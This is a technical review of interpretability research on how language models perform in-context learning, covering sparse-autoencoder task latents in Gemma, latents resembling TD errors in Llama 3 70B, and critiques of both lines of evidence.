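One experiment in the post is evidence against the illusion. The researchers cleaned a task vector at layer 4 of Phi-3, inserted it there and looked at the activations at layer 18. Many of the latents they found also appear in an ordinary task vector at layer 18. The model seems to have turned the artificial vector into its usual representation of the task, though the comparison is rough.

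### Executor latents

Among the latents that remained after cleaning, Kharlapenko and colleagues found a type they call task-execution features, or executors. An executor is most active on the token just before the model has to complete the task. In ordinary web text, the executor for opposites fires on the "and" in phrases such as "hot and cold".

To measure this on few-shot prompts, the researchers added up each latent's activation over all tokens of one type and divided by its total activation. They later did the same for a second type of latent, the detectors, which they found while tracing the circuit:

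| Token type | Executors | Detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89.8% | 0.0% |
| Output | 6.5% | 96.8% |
| Input | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Newline | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Some of this concentration comes from the search method for executors, because cleaning starts from activations at arrows and favors latents that help when added there. The web text is better evidence because the latents fire in the right places there without any arrows.

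The researchers then steered the model with one latent at a time. They added its direction at a fixed strength to the arrow token in prompts without examples and measured how much the loss fell on each task. Most of the strong latents helped with a single task. The heatmap makes these results look somewhat cleaner than they are, because it leaves out weak latents and sets small effects to zero. The unfiltered version still shows a few latents with a strong effect on each task, along with many that have weaker, less specific effects.

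One exception is the executor for translation out of English, which is shared by the tasks of translating into French, Spanish and Italian. The cleaned vectors for these tasks also contain latents that fire on foreign text and probably determine which language to use. Another exception is a latent for professions, which also improved performance on other tasks about people. A third is the executor for turning a present-tense verb into the past, which fires wherever a past-tense verb should come next, even if no present-tense verb came before. It seems to represent "a past-tense verb comes next" more than "convert this verb", so later layers would have to determine which verb to use.

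Subtracting executors gave less convincing results. The researchers took prompts with 32 examples and subtracted a latent's direction at every arrow, at a strength that lowered accuracy by at least 10 points on some task. The harm was far less task-specific than the benefit from adding executors, and subtracting latents with no particular connection to a task often lowered accuracy on it substantially. Adding an executor is enough to improve performance on a task, but these results don't show that the model depends on that executor when it has examples. Kharlapenko and colleagues also concluded that steering alone may not be enough to understand the mechanism.

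### Tracing the circuit

To find what activates the executors, they adapted a method called sparse feature circuits, which Marks and colleagues had developed on a model about one-thirtieth the size. It estimates how much each latent contributes to the model's performance and keeps the ones that contribute most. The contribution is the latent's indirect effect, the change in a performance measure $m$ when a researcher sets the latent $a$ to another value $a'$:

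$$\text{IE}(m; a) = m(x \mid do(a = a')) - m(x)$$

Running the model again for every latent would take too long, so the method estimates each latent's effect from a gradient. If a latent is active at 2 and the performance measure rises by 0.3 for every unit of activation, setting the latent to zero should lower performance by about 0.6. The estimate can be wrong when the model responds nonlinearly. In Gemma, it matched the true effects poorly in roughly the first six layers.

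The method needed three changes to handle few-shot prompts. First, each node in the circuit is a latent paired with a token type, with its effects summed over all tokens of that type. A latent for opposites is therefore one node on arrow tokens and another on output tokens, and the researchers can remove one without the other.

They also changed the loss to score the answers in all the pairs except the first, which gave more weight to the latents that carry out the task. The original method would have scored only the last answer, but latents for the task then often appeared harmful on the other pairs. The researchers suspect that copying matters more for the last answer because few-shot prompts are repetitive.

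Finally, they ablated latents by setting them to zero, reasoning that most latents are zero most of the time. The original method replaces them with their averages. An executor may have a similar value at every arrow across a batch of prompts for one task, so replacing it with its average could have little effect on task performance.

With 500 nodes, the circuits reached an average faithfulness of 0.6 on prompts that weren't used to find them, which means they kept about 60% of the performance that the model loses when everything is ablated. This score matches the harder cases in the original work, but 500 nodes are too many to read as an algorithm. When the researchers ablated only layers 11 and 12, they needed 10 to 60 nodes to reach the same faithfulness.

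The score also covers only part of the model. The search was limited to layers 10 to 17 of 18, partly because early layers mostly process individual tokens and partly because gradient estimates were poor there. The first ten layers stayed intact, so the circuit depends on whatever they had already computed about the examples. If those layers detect that "hot" and "cold" are opposites, the circuit leaves out that step.

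The circuits pass a test of specificity. For each task, the researchers removed the most important nodes until faithfulness fell to 0.3, then tested the other tasks. Performance fell mainly on the task whose nodes they had removed, although closely related tasks, such as naming a person's language and naming a place's language, also affected each other. This is better evidence of necessity than the subtraction experiment. But the researchers didn't try the harder control of testing the same task without examples, such as completing "the opposite of fast is". The executor for opposites also fires in ordinary text, so removing it might well impair the task with or without examples.

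### Detector latents and their link to executors

The circuits contained the second type of latent, task-detection features, or detectors. A detector fires on the token that completes an instance of a task, such as "cold" in "hot → cold". On few-shot prompts, almost all of its activation is on output tokens. One passage that strongly activates the detector for opposites gives a short-term target followed by a long-term one.

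Detectors act on output tokens, so to steer with them the researchers put the meaningless pair "X → Y" before the question and added the vector at "Y". Steering worked best at layers 10 and 11, and the researchers chose layer 11, just before the executors at layer 12. Steering with a task's strongest detector mostly helped that task and closely related ones. *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning* reports that plain averages over output tokens usually didn't induce the task, while cleaned ones often did. The steering evidence for detectors therefore depends more on cleaning than the evidence for executors does.

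Kharlapenko and colleagues used an ablation to connect the two types. They paired each task's strongest detector with its strongest executor, removed the detector's direction, and measured how far the executors' activations fell. For most tasks, removing the detector substantially reduced the matching executor's activation. The translation tasks also affected one another, which fits with their shared latents.

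The link was unusually weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form. The researchers do not explain why. One possible reason for professions is that several latents detect the task. The researchers note that the detectors for some tasks were split into narrow latents, such as one for journalism. Removing the strongest of these would leave the others in place.

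The researchers held the attention patterns fixed during this experiment, so it measures what the heads copied from the output tokens but not whether the detectors also affect where the heads attend. The effect on attention may matter at least as much, as it did for the task vectors that Wang and colleagues studied.

### Selecting a task or learning one

The results suggest the following procedure. Each completed pair activates a detector on its output token. At the next arrow, attention heads collect the detectors' signals and, with the MLP layers, activate an executor. Later layers combine the executor with the new input to produce the answer. In an opposites task, "cold" and "small" would each activate the detector, and the arrow after "fast" would activate the executor.

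This partly meets the tests for an extracted algorithm. The researchers identified a location and some stored variables, and they intervened on both kinds of latent. But they did not give an update rule, so there is no formula that could be run without Gemma. The ablation shows that the executor's activation falls without the detector, but not how much it rises with a second or third example. It would therefore be a guess to say that an executor's activation is a sum over the examples, with each detector's activation multiplied by the attention it receives and by a fixed weight.

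More fundamentally, Gemma may not be learning anything here, since it could already give opposites, translate common words and name capitals. Kharlapenko and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that separate detectors and executors make sense only if the model classifies the task (what Pan and colleagues call task recognition) instead of learning it.

Some detectors fit that description almost literally, because task recognition ignores which output belongs to which input. According to *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning*, the detector for the country-to-capital task fires on the names of capitals even when no country appears nearby, so it would presumably also fire on "France → Tokyo, Japan → Paris". The detector for opposites must respond to more than the output word, since "long" can't be identified as an opposite without a word like "short" before it. Running both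 detectors on prompts with swapped answers would show how much each depends on the pairing.

There are also theoretical reasons to doubt that a task vector could hold a newly learned rule of any complexity. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, conjecture that a task vector acts like a single example, formed as a weighted sum of the real ones. A single example says little about a complicated mapping. If a learner starts from zero and takes one gradient step on one pair $(x, y)$, it gets a linear map that sends a new input $x'$ to

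$$\hat{y} = \eta\,(x \cdot x')\,y$$

The answer is always a multiple of the same $y$, whatever the new input, so the map has rank one. If the conjecture is right, task vectors should fail on mappings of high rank, whose outputs vary in many directions, and Dong and colleagues confirmed this in large language models. An executor for opposites avoids this limitation because the pairs of opposites are already in the weights.

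Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, show what a fixed vector leaves out. Let $u$ be an attention head's output with examples in the prompt and $u'$ its output when the examples are hidden from it. Then

$$u = w\,u' + b$$

where $w$ is the share of attention that remains on tokens outside the examples and $b$ is what the head copies from the examples, weighted by attention. This holds exactly for any head and any prompt. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to the examples and copies the value 10 from them, so $w = 0.4$ and $b = 6$. If $u'$ is 5, the examples raise the output to 0.4 × 5 + 6 = 8, and adding 3 would have the same effect. But if another question gives $u' = 10$, the right output is 0.4 × 10 + 6 = 10, and adding 3 gives 13.

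Xiong and colleagues averaged $w$ and $b$ over prompts for one task and applied them at every layer and position of prompts without examples. Across four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and eight tasks, this did better overall than four methods that use fixed representations, including task vectors. Task vectors recovered much of the benefit of examples on simple tasks, such as converting words to capitals, but fell short on harder ones. A list of SAE latents with fixed strengths at one layer has the same limitation. Such a list may describe Gemma's 23 tasks adequately because those tasks are easy. Xiong and colleagues' method isn't an extracted learning rule either, because $w$ and $b$ come from runs in which the model reads the examples.

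### The objection that the task is spread over the examples

In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, a preprint from May, Cheng and Zhang (2026) challenge the idea that a single position holds the task. They studied Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, on eight tasks with five examples each. They averaged activations from prompts for one task, used them to replace activations on a prompt for another task, and counted how often the model switched to the first task. For example, they gave the model examples of repeating a word, replaced activations with ones from converting words to capitals, and checked whether "cat" became "CAT" instead of "cat cat".

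Replacing the activation at one position never caused a switch, at any layer, although a simple classifier could identify the task from the last token of the examples with 100% accuracy. Replacing all the output tokens in the examples at layer 8 caused a switch 94% of the time for this pair of tasks. Replacing all the input tokens had no effect. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the model stores a template for the output's format, spread over the examples. In a test that supports this, transfer failed between converting "cat" to "CAT" and converting it to "CAT.", although the operation is the same.

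Cheng and Zhang's title is stronger than these experiments can support. They tested the last token of the examples, a separator and the first token of the new question one at a time. They don't appear to have tested the last token before the answer, such as the final arrow, which is where researchers read task vectors. Their finding about output tokens also fits well with Gemma's detectors. If every completed pair activates a detector on its output token, replacing one output token leaves four others in place.

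Several supporting results are weak, and many of the percentages come from ten prompts. Averaged over all 56 pairs of tasks, the switch succeeded only 16.7% of the time. One of the few perfect scores came from moving the task of converting to capitals into prompts about doubling numbers. Converting "5" to capitals gives "5", so a model that copied its input would have counted as a success. The preprint also reports that adding noise to the first token of the question ruins the answer, and presents this as evidence that the question's position is needed for the task. But the noise may just destroy the word that the model is supposed to convert.

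There doesn't seem to be a published reply, but Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) had already tested the missing position in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, using three Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion weights. They took the activation at the final colon of a few-shot prompt, just before the answer, and used it to replace the activation at the same place in a prompt without examples. This single replacement restored much of the accuracy on most tasks, and activations from longer prompts restored more. The main findings also held in Qwen3 models.

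The same replacement didn't work at most of the other formatting tokens, even though a linear classifier could identify the task there. So Li and colleagues agree with Cheng and Zhang that identifying a task from a position doesn't prove that a replacement there can induce it. They disagree about whether a replacement at any single position can induce the task. The results are compatible if the examples' output tokens each hold part of the evidence about the task and the model combines it at the last token before the answer.

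Using a single position has limits. On two tasks, counting the colours or the fruits in a list of three words, vectors from prompts with 32 examples recovered less than half the accuracy that the examples themselves gave. Li and colleagues suggest that these tasks require the model to track a state, which may not fit in one vector. The point about output formats is also plausible, since Gemma's past-tense executor seems to specify the form of the next word rather than the operation that produces it. Nobody seems to have checked whether executors transfer between versions of a task that differ only in punctuation.

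### Evidence from other models

Gemma 1 2B is a small model from 2024, so it matters whether the findings hold in other models. Kharlapenko and colleagues repeated the steering experiment on Gemma 2 2B with two sizes of SAE. The executors were about as specific as before, but the researchers had to try several steering strengths for each one and keep the best. They traced circuits only in Gemma 1 2B, and nobody seems to have published a replication of the link between detectors and executors in a newer model.

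Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later test in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, using three kinds of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The model can't solve two of their tasks by recognizing a familiar task. In the first, the prompt assigns arbitrary labels to pairs of words, so that "produce" and "smell" together might mean "find". The second uses invented categories, as in "every storpist is a stopin". For each task, they selected the latents that were active just before the answer in at least 90% of the prompts.

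In one SAE, removing nine of these latents lowered accuracy on the arbitrary labels from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine others that were active about as often and as strongly left it at 93.6% on average. Across all tasks and SAEs, accuracy fell by 4 to 82 percentage points, always more than in the control.

The selected latents matter, but they are unlikely to store what the model has learned, because the labels differ between prompt families and a latent had to be active in nearly all families to be selected. A selected latent could instead mark a step in the learning algorithm's readout that every prompt requires, such as looking up the matching label, while the labels themselves stay in other latents or at other positions.

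Hoang and colleagues also removed single latents in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next words changed. For the latents from the few-shot tasks, the changes mostly pointed in different directions each time, and the researchers conclude that such latents rarely provide a stable direction for steering. This is compatible with the steering results in Gemma 1, because Kharlapenko and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answer, which can fall every time even if the correct answer is always a different word. For example, a perfect executor for opposites would raise "slow" after "fast" and "cold" after "hot", so its effect on individual words would have to vary with the question.

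## Llama 3 70B: sparse autoencoder features that track reward prediction errors

Demircan and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, simple reinforcement learning problems that it had to learn from the rewards in its prompt, whereas the Gemma study found latents for tasks that the model could mostly do already. They trained SAEs on Llama's activations and found latents that track the temporal difference (TD) error, which a standard family of learning algorithms uses to update its estimates. If Llama uses this signal in the same way, these latents are part of an update rule.

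### Learning from prediction errors

A reinforcement learner has to find out which actions pay off, and a reward may arrive several steps after the action that earned it. Q-learning, one of the TD methods, handles this delay by storing a value $Q(s, a)$ for every action $a$ in every state $s$. The value estimates how much reward will follow if the learner takes that action and chooses well afterwards, with later rewards counting slightly less. After each step, the learner computes the TD error:

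$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. The learner then moves the old value towards the new estimate at a learning rate $\alpha$:

$$Q(s, a) \leftarrow Q(s, a) + \alpha\,\delta$$

Suppose a learner values going left at 0.2. It goes left, receives no reward and reaches a state whose best action has a value of 1. With a discount of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.5, the prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.7, and the new value is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55. The value of going left rises even though the move earned no reward. A myopic learner, which sets the discount to zero, would compute an error of −0.2 and lower the value to 0.1.

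Experiments in several species have linked dopamine to reward prediction errors. Language models are trained to predict text, so it would be surprising to find a signal for these errors in one.

### A game with two choices

In the first task, Llama was prompted to act as an optimal reinforcement learning agent and collect as many points as possible. Each episode had two choices. The first, left or right, led to an apple or an orange and earned no points. The second, also left or right, earned some points and ended the episode. The same choices always had the same results, and the prompt included a log of all earlier episodes.

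Llama 3 70B played 100 runs of 30 episodes, with random choices in the first seven episodes of each run. It scored well above chance and often found the best pair of choices. Llama 3 8B scored near chance.

Demircan and colleagues fitted several learning models to Llama's choices. They scored each model by summing the negative log probabilities it assigned to those choices, so a lower score means a better fit. Q-learning scored 2,729 and the myopic learner 2,864. A model in which Llama repeats its most frequent choices scored 5,745, worse than guessing.

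Q-learning's advantage over the myopic learner is statistically reliable (p = 0.001 across the 100 runs) but small. Each run has 60 choices, or 46 without the random episodes, so the total difference of 135 is between 0.02 and 0.03 per choice. This is about the same as giving Llama's choice a probability of 61.5% instead of 60%. The two learners differ only in how they treat the first choice of an episode, because no future rewards follow the second.

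### Finding the latent

Llama has 80 blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer, and Demircan and colleagues trained a separate SAE on the output of every block. For each block, they collected 18,000 activation vectors at the word "pick" just before each choice. They used the standard game and two variants, one that changed the points halfway through and one that changed the effect of the first choice halfway through. These changes should cause large prediction errors, which would make an error signal easier to find.

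This is a small training set for an SAE. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, nearly as many as there were training vectors. Bricken and colleagues used billions of vectors. No more than a few dozen latents per block varied.

The researchers compared every latent's activation with the errors of a Q-learning model on the same games. The best match, in block 34, had a correlation of 0.58. Its activation jumped when an unexpected fruit or number of points appeared, including after the changes in the two variants. Other latents tracked the Q-values, and their correlations grew gradually over the blocks.

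A correlation of 0.58 means that the TD error accounts for about a third of the latent's variation. The correlation also depends on the definition of the error. Demircan and colleagues averaged the error over the last four steps, partly because a four-step window matched Llama's activations well.

With 18,000 measurements, a correlation this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even after a search over many latents and blocks. The bigger risk is that the chosen latent tracks something else that changes with the TD error. Suppose a learner expects 4 points, and four episodes give 9, 0, 6 and 2. If its expectation hardly changes, the errors are about 5, −4, 2 and −2, which correlate almost perfectly with the points themselves. A latent that tracks the latest number of points would then seem to track the error. The researchers compared the latents with the myopic learner's errors, but they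 don't report a comparison with the raw points.

### Switching the latent off

To test whether Llama uses the latent, Demircan and colleagues replaced the vector in block 34 before each choice with the SAE's reconstruction, with the latent set to zero. Llama earned significantly fewer points, and its choices became less like those of a Q-learner. When they removed the latent in block 34 with the lowest correlation to the TD error, the Q-learning model fitted the choices no worse. Both experiments used the SAE's reconstruction, so reconstruction errors can't explain the difference.

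This control is still fairly weak, because a latent that barely correlates with the error may also have been barely active, so removing it would change little. Hoang and colleagues used a stricter control in Gemma 2, matching latents for activity.

In a second intervention, the researchers multiplied the latent by −10 (in the 2024 preprint, Demircan and colleagues describe this as clamping it at −10). Latents in later blocks then correlated much less with both Q-values and TD errors. An SAE latent is never negative in normal use, so this pushes Llama into a state it wouldn't otherwise reach. Without a run that applies the same change to another latent, we can't tell whether the intervention disrupted a learning signal or damaged the later blocks more generally.

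Q-learning also makes a more precise prediction, which the study doesn't test. At a learning rate of 0.1, an error of 7 should raise the value of the action just taken by 0.7 and leave all other action values unchanged. After an expected outcome, researchers could set the latent to the level it normally has at an error of 7 and check for this change. Switching the latent off shows that it helps Llama choose well, but a latent for the latest reward would presumably help too.

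### Predicting another learner's moves

For the second task, Demircan and colleagues trained 50 Q-learning agents to reach a fixed goal from a fixed start on a 5-by-5 grid. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 point for every other move. Llama read a log of each agent's positions, moves and points, and predicted the agent's next move instead of choosing its own.

Llama's predictions improved over the 320 moves the researchers analysed. This could have been simple imitation, so they repeated the test with the same moves but random rewards. Llama's predictions were then less accurate. Leaving the rewards out made no difference while the agents were still exploring, but it made the predictions worse later on. Llama's predictions therefore depend on the rewards, at least to some extent.

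New SAEs for this task contained latents with much higher correlations. The researchers chose four with correlations of at least 0.75, one in each of four blocks from block 40 onward. Switching off all four made Llama's predictions significantly worse and lowered later correlations with Q-values and TD errors. Switching off weakly correlated latents in the same blocks barely affected its predictions.

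The task may partly explain the higher correlations. In a grid like this, TD errors shrink as an agent repeats its moves. If a move costs 1 point and leads to a square where an untried move is still valued at 0, a learning rate of 0.1 gives errors of −1, −0.9 and −0.81 on the first three tries. A latent that tracked how familiar a move was, or just how long the log had become, would follow the same trend. For this task, the researchers also used the agent's whole history to compute the error, which makes it even smoother. They compared the latents with a myopic learner and with one that received random rewards, but reported no comparison with a step count.

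At a reviewer's suggestion, they did test another simple alternative, a "Look-up" model that stores the episode with the highest reward and favours the action the agent took in the same state in that episode. It predicted Llama's choices in the two-choice game less well than Q-learning. On the 5-by-5 grid, its predictions were very similar to Llama's, because the agents took almost the same route every time.

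The researchers therefore moved to a 7-by-7 grid with a random starting square in every episode. Look-up's performance fell to around chance, while Llama still learned to predict the moves. The SAE latents also matched Q-values better than Look-up values on both grids, and the difference was greater on the larger one. This is good evidence that Llama does more than copy the best episode, but it doesn't show that Llama uses TD learning, because other rules can also work from a new starting square.

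### A map without rewards

TD learning can also build a kind of map. The successor representation is a table $M$ whose entry $M(s, j)$ is the expected number of future visits to state $j$ for a learner now in state $s$, with later visits counting less. When state $s$ leads to state $n$, the learner updates every entry in the row for $s$:

$$M(s, j) \leftarrow M(s, j) + \alpha\,\big(\mathbf{1}[s = j] + \gamma M(n, j) - M(s, j)\big)$$

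The term $\mathbf{1}[s = j]$ is 1 if $s$ and $j$ are the same state and 0 otherwise, so visits to $j$ take the place of rewards. Suppose the discount is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.05, and the entry for "horse" is 0.5 in the row for "cake" and 1 in the row for "gift". When "gift" follows "cake", the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the entry for "horse" in the row for "cake" rises by 0.05 × 0.4 to 0.52. The prediction of "horse" after "cake" becomes slightly stronger, although only "gift" has followed "cake". A table of direct transitions would record only the step from "cake" to "gift".

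For the third task, Demircan and colleagues built a graph of 15 words in three communities of five. Two bottleneck words in each community connect it to the others. Llama read random walks of 401 words on this graph and predicted the next word at every step. Each word has four neighbours, and the walk moves to one of them at random, so even perfect knowledge of the graph would give an expected accuracy of only 25%. Llama reached this level after about 100 steps and averaged 24.3%.

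In plots of Llama's vectors for the 15 words, the communities became visible across successive blocks, as they are in the successor representation. From about block 20 onward, a linear classifier could also tell which words were bottlenecks, even in runs with different words. SAE latents correlated more strongly with the successor representation (up to 0.62) than with a table of transition probabilities (0.49). They also matched the TD error (0.60) much better than a measure of how surprising each transition was (0.18). The second comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers computed the TD error over the whole history, while the surprise refers to the latest step.

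A network can also obtain the successor representation without any TD errors. If $T$ is the table of transition probabilities, then

$$M = I + \gamma T + \gamma^2 T^2 + \dots$$

A model could count transitions and combine the counts in this way, so a good match with $M$ doesn't show how Llama arrived at it.

The latent most strongly correlated with the TD error was in block 64, and switching it off lowered accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. Guessing among all 15 words would give about 7%, so Llama kept roughly 70% of its advantage over guessing. The communities also became less distinct in the next block. But Llama may have retained some information about them, because 18.9% is close to the 18% it would score by guessing at random among the five words of the current community.

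The correlation with the TD error soon recovered in later blocks, while the correlation with the successor representation stayed lower. Llama therefore either stores the TD error in more than one place or can recompute it. The slower recovery of the successor representation counts somewhat against the idea that the TD error builds it, although only about 15 blocks remained after the intervention for it to recover.

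### Other rules that could fit

The three tasks show that Llama learns from feedback and has latents that resemble TD errors. To conclude that it runs Q-learning, we would also have to rule out other learning algorithms. One alternative moves its value estimate for each choice towards the total points earned in the episode. Another is a planner that stores where each choice leads and what each state is worth, then computes the best route when needed.

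The variant of the game in which the first choice changes its effect could tell them apart. Suppose that going left used to lead to the apple, worth 2 points, and going right to the orange, worth 9. Left now leads to the orange. Llama goes left, sees the orange, makes the wrong second choice and gets 0 points. With a discount of 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1, the learners revise the value of going left, initially 2, as follows:

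| Learner | New estimate for going left | Value afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.99 × 9 = 8.91 | 2 + 0.1 × 6.91 = 2.69 |
| Learning from episode totals | 0 | 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.8 |
| Planning | 8.91 | 8.91 |

Demircan and colleagues recorded Llama's activations in this variant, but they don't report fitting either alternative to its choices.

The researchers acknowledge that Llama doesn't match Q-learning perfectly, and suggest adding a preference for repeating earlier choices. They also say that their SAEs are specific to each task. A general TD mechanism might be expected to use the same direction in the game, grid and graph tasks, but the study picked latents from different SAEs, mostly in different blocks, and doesn't compare their directions. The researchers also didn't repeat the analysis on a network with random weights, where SAEs can still produce latents that look meaningful.

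The largest gap, which the researchers acknowledge, is that nobody has traced the circuit Llama uses to compute the error or to change a stored value in response. The researchers took the Q-learning equations from a textbook and supplied the discount and the learning rate themselves, rather than reading the rule from the network. The resulting model runs without Llama and predicts Llama's choices better than the other models they tried.

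### How a transformer could run TD learning

Llama can't follow Q-learning exactly if it always computes the error in block 34. A Q-learner updates a value after each step and uses the new value to compute the next error. In a transformer, block 34 can read only the outputs of earlier blocks, even from earlier positions. Any value that the error changes will appear in block 35 or later, so block 34 can't use it at the next step. Block 34 would therefore have to compute each error afresh from the log.

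In theory, a transformer can avoid this problem by performing one update per layer, with each update using all the steps in the prompt at once. *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that linear attention can implement these updates, and that linear transformers trained on reinforcement learning problems learn TD methods.

The idea extends the gradient-descent construction for regression. Each token holds one step $i$ from the log, with a vector $x_i$ for the state, a vector $x_i'$ for the next state, and the current error $\delta_i$, which starts as the reward. If a state's value is $w \cdot x$, an update over all $n$ steps changes $w$ by $\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_i \delta_i x_i$. The error at step $j$ then becomes

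$$\delta_j \leftarrow \delta_j + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_i \delta_i\; x_i \cdot (\gamma x_j' - x_j)$$

This is a linear attention layer that copies the errors $\delta_i$ and compares $x_i$ with $\gamma x_j' - x_j$. Without a next state, the formula is the same as the gradient step of von Oswald and colleagues. In both cases, the memory is a list of remaining errors.

Zhao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, use a form of TD learning that makes the role of depth easy to see. If $\hat{r}$ lists the average reward in each state and $\hat{P}$ contains the observed transition probabilities, the values after $\ell$ updates are

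$$\hat{v}_\ell = \hat{r} + \gamma\hat{P}\,\hat{r} + \dots + (\gamma\hat{P})^{\ell-1}\,\hat{r}$$

Suppose state A leads to state B without a reward, and B gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With a discount of 0.9, the values of A and B are 0 and 1 after one update, and 0.9 and 1 after two. Each layer propagates information about the reward back by one step.

If Llama worked like this on the grid, its value estimates should become accurate in earlier blocks for squares near the goal than for squares far from it. The gradual rise in correlations over Llama's blocks is compatible with this prediction but doesn't test it, since many quantities are represented more clearly in later blocks.

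Other recent papers bring the theory closer to what Llama would need:

- *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) extends the TD construction from linear to softmax attention.
- *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (2026) adds the choice of the best next action, which most of the earlier constructions leave out because they only evaluate fixed behaviour. A softmax layer first averages the values of the possible next actions, giving the highest value the most weight, and a linear layer then performs the update. If two actions have values of 1 and 0, and the layer multiplies them by 4 before applying softmax, the average is 0.98, close to the true maximum of 1.

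Zhao and colleagues also prove that a network can reproduce the TD updates without storing every step of the log, because a few combinations of states can carry all the information that the updates use. In one task, a compressed memory accurate to 0.01 took up 88.7% less space than a compact table of the usual TD statistics. A TD learner's stored variables may therefore not correspond to individual steps or Q-values, so an SAE search for latents that match each Q-value could miss them.

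All this theory concerns small networks that receive states and rewards directly as numbers. It shows that a transformer could learn this way, but Llama would first have to extract the states and rewards from text, and such problems were not its main training task.

### Copying as an explanation for the map

Researchers have debated a similar graph task in more detail. *ICLR* (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B random walks on graphs of unrelated words, such as a 4-by-4 grid. As the walk got longer, the model's vectors for the 16 words began to form a grid too. The original interpretation was that the model reorganizes its representations and uses them to predict valid steps.

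*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation. Consecutive words in a random walk are always neighbours, so copying by induction heads always yields a valid step. After about 1,000 words, the model gave roughly 90% of its probability to valid words. Removing 32 induction heads lowered that share to about 40%. Removing 32 heads that copy the previous token lowered it to about 30%, and removing 32 random heads left it at about 85%.

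An attention head that copies the previous token could also produce the map. At every position, such a head adds information about the previous word, which is always a neighbour on the grid, to the current word's vector. The post imitates this by taking 16 random vectors and adding to each the average of its neighbours' vectors. One round was enough for the grid to appear in a plot.

In matrix terms, that round computes $I + T$, the first two terms of the sum that defines the successor representation with a discount of 1. Attention heads that copy neighbouring words could therefore account for some of the correlation that Demircan and colleagues found between latents and the successor representation. They themselves ask whether induction heads could give rise to their TD representations. However, the post studies a smaller model on a different graph and can't explain why the grid appears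 only after many words.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) also supports the copying account. When researchers removed the induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the models' performance on artificial sequences fell to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model also got much worse after the removal but stayed above chance.

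In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that copying is only part of the explanation. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring and found both shapes in Llama 3.1 8B's activations at once, in separate subspaces. Replacing the final activation in a ring prompt with one from a grid prompt made the model prefer grid neighbours in late layers, even for pairs of words that had never been adjacent in the ring prompt.

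That last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the grid prompt contained walks on the grid, and the transferred activation may only hold predictions that induction heads had already made there. Steering is better evidence, since one averaged direction moved the model 45% of the way from ring to grid preferences, while random and mislabelled directions did almost nothing. But steering worked much less well for the unseen pairs. By the researchers' own measure, the activations also followed the graph slightly less closely when the context was longer. Both sides of this debate can explain the map without a TD error.

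*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) finds that models form representations of the graph but have difficulty using them. Llama may therefore not use its information about bottleneck words.

SAEs may not be the best tool for this kind of structure either, because they encode each activation vector separately, while the graph exists only in the order of the words. *Priors in Time* (2025) compares SAEs with a method that splits each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a part that is new. The predictable part showed the graph clearly, but the SAE latents reflected it only partially.

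### Evidence from other language models

Demircan and colleagues repeated most of their analyses on Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B. On the grid and the graph, the results closely matched those from Llama. In the two-choice game, Gemma and Qwen did worse than Llama and the learning models fitted their choices less well, but the SAE correlations were similar.

This result is mixed for the theory, because it shows that the correlations aren't peculiar to Llama but also that a model can have them without learning the game as well as Llama does. The replications cover behaviour and correlations, but the paper reports interventions only for Llama. No other group seems to have published a replication of those interventions or a direct critique of the study.

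*Reward Is Enough* (2025) examined attention in Qwen3 32B as it improved its creative writing from numerical scores in the prompt. Many heads attended more to earlier responses with high scores, and others to those with low scores. A model could use such heads to imitate its successes and avoid its failures without computing a TD error. However, the finding is only a correlation, and the writing task lacks the grid task's sequence of states.

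The closest parallel is *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026). It studies models solving mathematics problems and defines the value of a partial solution as the probability that the model will answer correctly. Ignoring any discount, the TD error is the change in this probability from one paragraph to the next. If a paragraph raises the chance of success from 30% to 80%, the error is 0.5.

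Xu and colleagues trained small probes to predict values and errors from the individual entries of the residual stream, which they call neurons. Less than 1% of the neurons were enough to predict either one. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, setting the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one early layer cut accuracy on a mathematics test from 75.2% to 37.0%, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the value neurons changed accuracy on two tests of factual recall by less than 4 points.

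The researchers call these interventions preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with entries that have unusually large activations, and removing those entries could harm performance for other reasons. The signals also have a different role from the one Demircan and colleagues propose. The model receives no rewards in its prompt and isn't learning a new task, so a neuron that tracks its chances of success could be a running estimate of confidence that isn't used to update anything.

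## Tests of the tool: sparse autoencoders on untrained and sparse-by-design networks

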